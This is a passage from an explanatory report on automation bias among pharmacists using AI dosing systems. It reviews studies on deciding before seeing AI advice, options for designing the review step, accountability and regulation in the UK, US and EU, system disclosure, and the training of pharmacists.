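The study is weak evidence of blind trust. The interviewer, a doctor, announced a staged "correct" answer after each case, which could make the AI look accurate. The dispensers' own first answers were right only 31% of the time, and the random AI was right 27.5% of the time, so they lost little accuracy by switching to its answers. The variation between individuals is the finding most likely to matter in pharmacies. A department whose pharmacists follow wrong advice 25% of the time on average may have several careful reviewers and one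 who accepts most of it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A department can ask pharmacists to write down their own decision before the system shows its recommendation. This gives them an answer to compare with the advice and forces them to read the patient's record first. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing.

The clearest evidence that making a judgment before seeing AI advice protects people from wrong advice comes from teaching. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One judged classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, another saw the advice first, and the third had no AI. For each of 12 scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if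 both matched an expert panel's choices. Half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading.

| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct answers, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who had decided before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. The trainees who decided first still changed some of their answers after seeing the advice. They changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 19.5% of cases when the advice was good, and a correct answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases when it was misleading.

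The experiment was too small to establish that the two groups did equally well under good advice. The measured loss was one point, but the confidence interval allows for a true loss of roughly 12 points. The trainees were also still learning to make these judgements, so experienced pharmacists might gain less from the exercise or be less willing to change their answers.

The value of deciding first also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In Yan's figures, deciding first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice is misleading and lowers it by 1.0 point when the advice is good. It improves average accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong (1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 16.2)). If the true loss under good advice were five points, the threshold would be 24%. A good dosing system should have an error rate below both thresholds. At an error rate of 1%, using Yan's original figures,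 deciding first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong dose did at least six times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could easily be true of vancomycin for a patient with failing kidneys, but probably isn't for a mild laxative.

Clinicians do sometimes stick to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who decided before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely revised their answers and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who decided first missed some useful corrections. But seeing the advice first improved performance only slightly, because it also led radiologists to follow the AI's errors.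 The Mayo Clinic pharmacists, who also decided first, mostly kept their own doses.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and others in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis. But a 2025 preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage when 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the LLM's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors' answers without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the LLM's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

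These results fit the arithmetic above. The LLM alone scored about as well as the doctors did with its help, so the doctors had more to gain than lose from its advice. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong advice, so their trial could not test whether deciding before seeing the advice protects doctors from its errors.

In the group that decided first, the doctors pasted their own answers into the LLM along with the case. The LLM was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis was still biased towards them. This flaw matters for any LLM used this way, because a second opinion that copies the first is useless as a check. The software should therefore generate its recommendation without access to the pharmacist's answer, and only then show the two together.

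The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they decided first. The doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when the LLM did, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant. For a pharmacist who spends five minutes on each of 60 orders, 15% would add 45 minutes to the shift. Few departments can spare that much time, which is a good reason to reserve the step for high-risk drugs and unstable patients.

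### Other ways to arrange the review

Some systems give advice only on request or after a delay. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which these measures improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but took more time. Advice on request also depends on the pharmacist already suspecting a problem. Clinicians in the antibiotic study rarely opened optional explanations, and they might neglect optional warnings too. The system should interrupt the pharmacist when it detects a dangerous interaction or a tenfold overdose.

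Another approach is to let the pharmacist decide and have the AI interrupt only if it disagrees. Wrong challenges reduce trust, and such a system also has to interrupt often. In the bottle-check results of Kim, Rowell and colleagues, the AI challenged 1,031 of the 4,774 decisions analysed. The pharmacist was right in 837 of these cases (81%), and the AI was right in the other 194. Those 194 covered about four-fifths of the pharmacists' mistakes, though the paper doesn't report how many the pharmacists then corrected.

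Most of these false challenges arose because the researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy to about 79%. If the AI were right 98.5% of the time and the pharmacists' error rate stayed the same, about 50 of every 65 challenges would be justified, assuming the two made mistakes independently. The design could therefore be useful with a good model even if it is a nuisance with a mediocre one.

A list of AI treatment options needs as much checking as a single recommended dose, because the list can influence what clinicians choose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of an AI listed treatment plans for clinicians to consider. When it listed poor plans, the share of clinicians who chose one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Another version listed plans to avoid. When that list wrongly included a good plan, the share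 choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Many systems require a reason when a pharmacist refuses advice but not when she accepts it, which makes accepting easier even when she has doubts. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* proposes that pharmacists accept, modify or dismiss each suggestion and give a short reason code whichever they choose. Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, and a required reason might help. But the override records discussed earlier show that people will enter "reviewed" if the form lets them. It is better to ask a question that the pharmacist can only answer from the patient's record, such as "What is the latest creatinine, and is it rising?"

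High-risk drugs may need a second pharmacist, whose check is much more useful if it is independent. Suppose each pharmacist misses 17% of unsafe doses, as the doctors in the simulation did. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17). If the second pharmacist signs half the orders without checking them, about 10% will get past both. Knowing the first pharmacist's answer could have a similar effect. In an experiment Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The second pharmacist should therefore work from the patient's record before seeing the proposed doses.

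Reviewing only the orders that the system flags saves the most time. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* recommends a limited version, in which an LLM screens for simple errors such as a wrong dosage form, while pharmacists still review complex and high-risk prescriptions. But staff may mistake the absence of a flag for approval, a concern that Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) raise in the editorial *When Silence Signals Safety*.

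They present no data, but a breast-screening study described by Sánchez supports the concern. Ten British readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The readers could still see the whole image, whereas a pharmacist who reviews only flagged orders would not see the others.

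A pharmacist who reviewed only the orders flagged by the Montréal model would be spared 96% of the work, but she would never see the three-quarters of atypical orders that the model missed. Before relying on flags, a department should have pharmacists review a random sample of unflagged orders to estimate how many problems the system misses. Pharmacists should still review every order for high-risk drugs.

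### One vancomycin order, step by step

The 61-year-old, 68 kg man can show how these measures fit together. In this invented version, his creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL yesterday and is 2.3 today, but the system calculated his dose before today's result arrived. Yesterday's value gives a creatinine clearance of about 62 mL per minute, while today's gives about 32. If his vancomycin clearance changes in proportion, the system has assumed 3.8 litres an hour when the true figure is 2. It recommends 1,000 mg every 12 hours and predicts an AUC of 526, which looks ideal, but the real AUC would be 1,000, far above the range.

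1. The software compares the date of each input with the newest results in the record. If it finds a later creatinine, it recalculates before showing a dose. This should catch outdated and missing data, but it will fail if the laboratory result hasn't yet reached the record.
2. The pharmacist reads the chart and enters a rough plan before she sees the recommendation. Here, she calls the laboratory because his urine output has dropped, learns the new creatinine, and writes "about 1,000 mg a day, kidneys getting worse". This should catch facts that the system lacks, including the site of the infection.
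3. The screen shows both plans with the inputs, their dates and the predicted AUC under each. She sees that the system used yesterday's creatinine. The same comparison should catch her own slips, such as entering his weight as 86 kg.
4. If the daily doses still differ by more than a set amount, such as 20%, the software selects neither by default. She chooses one and records the fact that decided it. This should catch both automatic acceptance and a first answer that she is keeping only because it was hers.
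5. Because his kidney function is changing, a second pharmacist works out a dose from the record without seeing either plan. This should catch errors of judgement, such as allowing too little for a creatinine that is still rising. The two pharmacists discuss any large difference and can refuse the system's dose without anyone else's permission.
6. The pharmacist orders a blood level along with the dose and names the person who will act on it. This should catch an error in the estimated clearance that nobody could have seen beforehand.

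No trial appears to have tested this sequence as a whole, so a department should time it and test it on past cases with known errors. For a first vancomycin dose, the rough plan may add little work, since most of the Mayo Clinic pharmacists already spent up to ten minutes working out the dose. Involving a second pharmacist adds the most work.

Some errors would pass every step before the blood test. If a nurse mistakenly recorded the man's weight as 86 kg on admission, the system and both pharmacists would use that number and might agree on the same wrong dose. Weighing him again would reveal the mistake before he received the drug, so confirming at least one critical input at the bedside is worthwhile for high-risk orders.

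## Settling who is responsible and what must be disclosed

If the 61-year-old man's kidneys fail after an overdose of vancomycin, someone will ask the pharmacist why she ordered that dose. Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), states in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026) that pharmacists remain personally accountable for their decisions when they use AI and must be ready to explain how they exercised their professional judgement. Saying that the system recommended the dose would not explain her judgement, so a pharmacist who cannot see the basis of a recommendation may have good reason to refuse it, even if the system is usually right.

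### How accountability can favour refusal

Suppose a pharmacist and a dosing system disagree about the doses for 100 patients, and the system is right for 60 of them, she is right for 30, and both are wrong for 10. Her patients would do better if she always followed the system, because 40 would get a wrong dose, compared with 70 if she always kept her own.

However, she can explain her own doses but not the system's. If a mistake made on unexplained advice counts twice as heavily against her, the 40 mistakes from following the system count as 80, more than the 70 from refusing it. Refusing is safer for her, though worse for her patients, whenever a mistake on unexplained advice counts more than 1.75 times as heavily (70 ÷ 40). The factor of two is only an assumption, but the example shows how a careful professional could refuse advice that she believes is usually better than her own.

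A department can make following the advice easier to defend by testing the system on its own patients and stating in writing which of them it is for. A pharmacist can then cite that evidence and the checks she made. The GPhC expects her to understand the tool's intended use, limitations and biases, to be trained to use it, and to review its output for errors. It does not ask her to understand every calculation inside the model.

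Pharmacists cannot protect themselves by rejecting every AI recommendation, because they can also be blamed for overriding correct advice. The software records the warning and the pharmacist's decision to dismiss it, and someone may read that record after the patient has come to harm. The GPhC may investigate a concern that a pharmacist did not use their judgement appropriately with an AI tool, and that wording is broad enough to cover ignoring a sound warning as well as following a bad one.

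| What happened | What she may have to explain | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| She followed wrong advice | Why the dose seemed right for this patient | The inputs she checked, and that the patient was within the system's intended use |
| She overrode right advice | Why she thought the system was wrong | The fact that decided it, such as a falling urine output |
| The system gave no warning and she missed the problem | Whether she checked the order herself | What the system was meant to check, and what it left to her |

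Responsibility includes liability to compensate patients as well as professional accountability. A regulator can restrict or end a pharmacist's right to practise. A patient can seek compensation, often from the employer, since employers are commonly liable for staff mistakes at work. The hospital may in turn have a claim against the supplier. Discipline and compensation are separate, so a pharmacist could keep her licence even if the hospital pays, or face an investigation even if nobody does.

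### What pharmacists do without clear rules

Pharmacists in Ontario raised questions about both disciplinary and civil liability in *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice*. Two researchers at the University of Toronto interviewed 24 community pharmacists by video for about 40 minutes each. All had at least two years' experience and spent at least 24 hours a week on direct patient care.

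All 24 interviewees had used AI on a personal device at work, typically ChatGPT on a phone, because it was quicker than waiting for a pharmacy computer. None mentioned patient privacy as a problem until the interviewer raised it. Most believed their employer's software used AI for tasks such as checking interactions and allergies, but they weren't sure. A pharmacist could therefore be using AI without knowing it and still be accountable for that use.

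They had all taught themselves to use AI. One described trying it out "in situations where you kinda already know the answer". This is a sensible way to start, but it tests the tool on questions where the pharmacist needs it least.

Many of the pharmacists' questions were about disagreement and error. They wanted to know whether a pharmacist who disagrees with an AI recommendation has to tell the patient or write it down, and whether one who follows advice that turns out to be harmful bears all of the liability or some of it. Most wanted the regulator to decide which products pharmacists may use, and all supported a central list of approved ones. Because they are experts in medicines and not in computing, they rejected the suggestion that pharmacists should educate themselves and apply existing professional standards.

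*Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* drew its participants from 52 people who answered an email about the research, and it excluded hospital pharmacists. It is therefore better evidence of the questions pharmacists have than of how common each worry is. It also doesn't show that unclear liability makes pharmacists refuse AI advice, since its participants worried about liability and used AI anyway. Unclear rules may encourage careless use of a convenient chatbot as much as they discourage use of a hospital's tested dosing system.

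British pharmacists will not get such a list from their regulator, the GPhC, which has no role in assessing the clinical safety or technical performance of AI products. It expects pharmacy owners to carry out due diligence and demonstrate it at inspections. This arrangement is defensible because a product on an approved list could still perform badly with a particular hospital's patients and data. But a small pharmacy may be unable to do these checks. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen likewise says that when each American hospital has to evaluate and monitor AI for itself, some can't afford it.

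### Individual accountability and shared responsibility

The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), a British membership body that arranges indemnity insurance for pharmacists, announced guidance on AI in August 2026, calling its approach "Professional-in-the-Loop". The PDA (2026) advises pharmacists to keep active oversight of any decision that AI may influence, and warns that they remain accountable for it. The PDA takes no side on whether pharmacists should use AI, and aims to help them make decisions they can defend. *AI uses in healthcare* (PDA, 2026), the first document in the series, is not due for review until August 2028, so a department will need a more current source for details of products or law.

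Telling pharmacists that they are accountable does not give them a way to check an opaque recommendation. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI In Healthcare* reports that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations. It also summarises 761 responses to a call for evidence from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Across the groups that responded, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. People who answer such a call are likely to have strong views, but the agreement is notable because patients, clinicians and manufacturers have different interests in where liability falls.

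The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, set up the Commission in September 2025. The Commission published its report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, on 10 September 2026. It proposes a shared-responsibility model, with distinct duties for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission's concern that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". To address this, the Commission wants contracts between suppliers and healthcare providers to state who will put each risk control in place. It also wants the health department to bring organisations together so that patients who receive substandard care have access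 to redress.

These positions are compatible if each party answers for what it could have noticed or prevented. Suppose a supplier's update changes how the software estimates clearance, and doses for patients over 85 rise by 15%. The supplier knows about the change, and the hospital can find its effect by rerunning its test cases, but a pharmacist looking at one patient has almost no chance of noticing it. If the update instead made the software read 68 kg as 68 pounds, a dose based on weight would fall by more than half, and a pharmacist who approved it would be partly responsible. A contract can divide responsibility for the first kind of failure between the supplier and the hospital, but it can't change what the regulator expects of the pharmacist in the second.

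The Commission also recommends staged authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well in practice. The MHRA would monitor AI devices for as long as they were in use, and the public could search for safety information and incidents involving a particular product. A pharmacist who suspected a fault could then check whether other hospitals had reported it.

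None of this is law yet. The UK government responded on 6 October 2026, and the law firm Burges Salmon reports in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that the MHRA accepted all 44 recommendations but made no immediate legal changes. The Commission's report called for professionals to have clarity about their responsibilities. Marshall (2026) points out in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* that The Pharmaceutical Journal had told pharmacists the same thing more than 18 months earlier. A department buying a system now still has to settle these responsibilities itself.

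### Which tools the law covers

Cohen says that no federal regulator reviews the vast majority of medical AI in the United States, though pharmacists may assume that a regulator has examined any software a hospital lets them use.

One reason is an exemption for decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

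1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

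The fourth condition deals with opacity. A vancomycin calculator that shows the weight, creatinine, equation and estimated clearance arguably meets it, but a neural network that shows only a dose does not. The FDA exempts tools that meet the conditions because the pharmacist is supposed to be able to check them, but if she has 60 orders to review in a shift, a tool may go unchecked by both her and the FDA. The FDA has revised its guidance on the exemption more than once, so a supplier that claims it should name the version it relied on and show how a pharmacist would review the basis of a dose. The exemption covers advice about care, so it is unclear how the law treats a system that only checks whether tablets match a label.

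A separate US rule, HTI-1, required suppliers of certified electronic health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply with it, including each tool's intended use, training data, test results and maintenance. It placed no such duty on makers of separate dosing products or chatbots. Federal officials have since proposed removing the requirement, so American hospitals should require these disclosures in their contracts rather than rely on the rule.

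The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design the system so that users can interpret its output, and must provide instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known limits. People overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse its recommendations. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

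These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for uses the Act lists by purpose, such as emergency triage, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical device software that recommends doses would usually fall into the second group, so August 2028 is the more relevant date for most pharmacies.

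Software that only applies rules written by people, such as a fixed dosing table, is not AI under the Act. Products that combine such rules with AI are harder to classify. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, an industry body, told the European Commission that its draft guidelines on high-risk AI could create legal uncertainty for such devices. One example is a dosing product that uses a pharmacokinetic equation with a machine-learned estimate of clearance.

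In the UK, the MHRA regulates many healthcare AI products as medical devices, but an outside body has not necessarily assessed each one. HTN reports that the Commission found many manufacturers declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class, which leaves little known about the products' risks and benefits. A department should therefore ask who assessed a product as well as whether it is a registered device.

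Whether medical device rules apply to a product generally depends on what its supplier intends it for. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use may fall outside them, even if a pharmacist asks it for a vancomycin dose. The Ontario pharmacists' most common tool may therefore have the fewest legal safeguards. Their employers are better placed than a device regulator to decide whether they may use it.

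### Disclosure about the system and reasons for one dose

Laws and professional guidance often use "transparency" for both general information about the system and the reasons for a particular recommendation.

| | About the system | About one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Intended use, training data, tested accuracy, limits and updates | The inputs used, their dates, the calculation and the predicted result |
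| Example for vancomycin | "Not tested in patients on dialysis" | "Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, measured yesterday" |
| When a pharmacist needs it | Before first use and after every update | While deciding on the dose |
| Error it can reveal | Using the system for the wrong kind of patient | Using the wrong facts about the right kind of patient |

Explaining a recommendation can't replace disclosing how the system was tested, or vice versa. For example, a supplier could show a clear calculation for a dialysis patient without mentioning that nobody had tested the system on such patients.

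Suppliers may soon have to disclose more about their systems. In *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve expects the Commission's recommendations to increase the use of model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and "dynamic labelling", which can change as the product does. The Commission also wants suppliers to use predetermined change control plans, which set limits on planned changes to an adaptive device, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. A department can already ask for such a plan to see, for instance, whether the supplier may retrain the dosing model on new patients without asking first.

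Neither kind of information is likely to change pharmacists' trust reliably. Experiments on explaining individual recommendations, mostly with doctors, have had mixed results.

There is even less evidence on the effect of disclosing information about the system. The Mayo Clinic pharmacists got only a general assurance about their system, and there was no comparison group to show its effect. The Michigan trials varied what pharmacists saw about each bottle, not what they knew about the AI's training or testing. Members of the public told the Commission that transparency about the use of AI was a condition of their support. That is a good reason to provide it, but patients are not in the pharmacist's position, and what people ask for in a workshop may not change their minds later.

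The better argument for system disclosure is that pharmacists learn from it when not to rely on the advice, so a good data sheet should lower their trust in the advice for some patients. A supplier that judges disclosure by whether trust goes up would count that drop as a failure.

The GPhC expects pharmacists to explain to patients how AI is being used in their care, along with the risks and benefits, and to seek consent where necessary. It does not list the situations that need consent, and the Ontario pharmacists were also confused about when consent was needed. For a vancomycin dose, a department might agree on a sentence for pharmacists to use once they have checked the dose, such as "A computer program suggested your dose, and a pharmacist checked it against your blood tests."

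### Questions to answer in writing

Duke University (2026) recommends that health systems define who is responsible for the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. Before pharmacists use a tool, the department should have written answers to the following questions, each signed by the person or company responsible for it.

1. Which decisions and which patients is the system for, and which patients does it exclude? Does the supplier's stated purpose match the department's?
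2. Has a regulator or another outside body assessed it? If the supplier classified the product itself or claims an exemption, on what grounds?
3. What data did the developer train it on, how accurate was it in each group of patients, and what did the hospital's own test find?
4. How much notice will the supplier give of a change, and who can suspend the system if a new version performs worse?
5. Can the pharmacist see the inputs, their dates and the calculation for each recommendation? If not, what should she check instead?
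6. When may she follow the advice without a second opinion, and can she refuse it on her own authority? What does she have to record in each case?
7. Who is responsible for a wrong weight in the record, a failed laboratory connection or an undetected software fault?
8. Do the hospital's insurance and the pharmacist's own indemnity cover decisions made with this system, including a decision to override it? A policy that does not mention AI leaves this uncertain, so the insurer should confirm it.
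9. What will staff tell patients about the system, when will they ask for consent, and who will speak to a patient harmed by an error?
10. Where do staff report faults, and who acts on the reports? Mondaq's summary of the call for evidence notes that many British clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting safety problems, already covers AI medical devices.
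11. Which other AI tools may pharmacists use at work, and what patient information may they enter? The answer should cover chatbots on personal phones.

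## Training pharmacists and measuring their reliance

The GPhC expects pharmacists to be trained in the AI tools they use. Krol reported that the Royal College of Pharmacy also saw a need for education and training in its 2026 survey. Training can be a general course on how AI works and why it makes errors, a briefing on the errors a hospital has found in its own dosing system, or practice in which pharmacists decide on cases with the system's advice and then learn whether they were right. Most available studies concern general courses, and few measured whether the courses improved people's decisions.

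### General courses

People who teach themselves to use AI may find the tools easy to use but their errors hard to judge. *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria* (Alajlani, Alnokkari and Aljerf, 2026) surveyed 295 students, 95.3% of whom had no formal AI training. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students on average rated AI 3.57 for ease of learning and 3.61 for the clarity of its interfaces. They rated themselves lower on judging whether an answer was credible (2.75) and on dealing with wrong answers (2.68). Yet 70.3% of those who used AI for their studies used it to look up drug information.

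These are self-assessments, and more than four-fifths of the students attended one university. A student who doubts her ability to judge an answer may also check it more carefully than a more confident student.

Confidence can rise after even a short course. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital doctors in training compared the output of AI tools and then appraised an LLM's recommendations. The share of respondents who were confident that they could appraise AI output critically rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% afterwards. The share who worried about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, while trust in AI tools changed little. Only 44 doctors answered the second survey, compared with 53 for the first, and their answers don't show whether they had become better at finding errors. The combination of more confidence and more worry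 looks healthy, but doctors may check less if their confidence grows faster than their skill.

A trial in Pakistan did measure decisions. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

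| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well in the three cases without errors, the loss in the three with errors was about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the advice, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

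Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation were therefore still vulnerable to wrong advice. The course may have helped, but because all 44 doctors had taken it, nobody can tell whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points or 30.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation. Of the 58 trained doctors who completed the trial, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. The paper presents this as support for AI education, but both groups were trained, and they differed only in access to the LLM. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which gave credit for evidence and next steps as well as the diagnosis, but the gap suggests that the trained doctors also failed to use good advice.

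### Teaching one system's known errors

A pharmacist who has been told that a system recommends too high a dose for patients whose creatinine is rising knows when to calculate the dose herself. A general warning that "LLMs can be wrong" doesn't help her decide which doses to check, because it applies to every answer. A department that has tested a system on its own patients already has the results it needs to give pharmacists specific warnings.

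The closest evidence comes from a study that tested a display rather than a training course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three LLMs of different families. The group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

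The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The traffic light probably mattered more, because the benchmark figure was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. If so, a department should include its warning about rising creatinine in the briefing and also show it on the screen when a patient's creatinine is rising.

A list of known errors can go out of date with the next software update, and pharmacists may watch less carefully for faults that aren't on it.

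### Practice on cases

No published trial appears to have trained pharmacists to use an AI system and then measured whether they followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. The closest studies involve students and mostly measured opinions or acceptance of a single answer.

Diyaben Patel, a clinical pharmacist in Indiana, describes one such exercise in Drug Topics' *Q&A* (2026). Only 17.5% of pharmacy students judged a chatbot's drug information usable without changes, and she concludes that students can develop discernment when they have a framework. But a student who distrusts all chatbots would also have rejected that answer, so the exercise would need to include good answers as well as bad ones to measure discernment.

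Pharmacy students at the University of Florida listened to AI-generated podcasts about research articles they had been assigned to present. In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked them to look for inaccurate, misleading and missing information. The exercise is sensible because the students can check each podcast against an article they know. But the study explored the students' perspectives, so it does not show that they find more errors in later work.

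Practice without feedback may teach little. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and then a case in which they ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues suggest following such cases with a teacher-led discussion, in which the 26 students would at least learn that they had gone wrong.

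### Does experience help?

Surveys of attitudes give a department little reason to train only its newest staff or only its oldest. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) reports a study of 99 licensed American pharmacists that measured propensity to trust automation, a person's general inclination to trust automated systems. Older pharmacists and those with more than 21 years' experience scored higher. The researchers suggested that earlier exposure and training might increase younger pharmacists' trust.

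The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that years of using pharmacy technology made anyone more trusting. Pharmacists who disliked the technology may have left the profession. Raising younger pharmacists' trust would be the wrong goal if it led them to accept more incorrect advice.

Other surveys don't show the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, a survey of 340 pharmacists, those with one to five years' experience scored higher than those with more than ten on both the benefits of AI (3.8 compared with 3.5) and concerns about it (4.0 compared with 3.6). *Attitudes, Willingness, and Barriers Among Hospital Pharmacists Toward Artificial Intelligence Integration* found no association between willingness to adopt AI and either age or experience, but it classed only six of 93 pharmacists as more willing, so it was unlikely to detect one.

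Experience may matter more for catching errors than for attitudes. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, experience reduced the harm of wrong advice but did not remove it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that training level had a strong protective effect against automation bias among 20 radiology residents (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was very small, and the training was in radiology, not AI. Still, a trusting pharmacist with 25 years' experience may be better at catching a wrong dose than a sceptical newcomer. A department can test this by giving both the same cases.

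### A practice session

A practice session needs both correct and incorrect advice, because otherwise pharmacists could get full marks by rejecting everything. A hypothetical session on vancomycin might have 12 cases.

| Advice | Cases | Example | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and expected | 4 | A standard dose for an adult with stable kidneys | Whether she accepts it without needless delay |
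| Right but surprising | 3 | A high dose for a young trauma patient who clears the drug unusually fast | Whether she will change her mind |
| Obviously wrong | 2 | 10,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg | Whether she reads the dose at all |
| Plausibly wrong | 3 | An ordinary dose for a frail man whose blood test hides weak kidneys | Whether she compares the inputs with the patient |

The frail man could be 82 years old, weigh 50 kg and have been in bed for months. With a creatinine of 0.5 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault equation gives him a clearance of (140 − 82) × 50 ÷ (72 × 0.5), or about 81 mL per minute. The arithmetic is correct, but the result may overstate his kidney function. Muscle produces creatinine, and he has so little muscle that his level would be low even if his kidneys were weak. A pharmacist who only checks the calculation will see a healthy clearance and approve the dose.

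For each case, the pharmacist writes down her own dose before seeing the system's, as in the decide-first procedure, then makes a final choice on the same screen she uses at work. The facilitator shouldn't reveal the answer immediately. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology* notes that feedback helps only when it improves the learner's next attempt, and recommends asking which patient variable would change the answer before the learner revises it. The facilitator could ask what would make a creatinine of 0.5 misleading, let her reconsider, and then explain the case. Testing her on another patient whose creatinine is misleading, such as an amputee, would show whether she had learned the principle or only the answer.

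Pharmacists should work through some cases under realistic time pressure, because someone who finds every error in a classroom may miss some at the end of a night shift. Veeva's record of the Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts and a preference for speed over thoroughness among the conditions that may encourage uncritical acceptance of LLM output.

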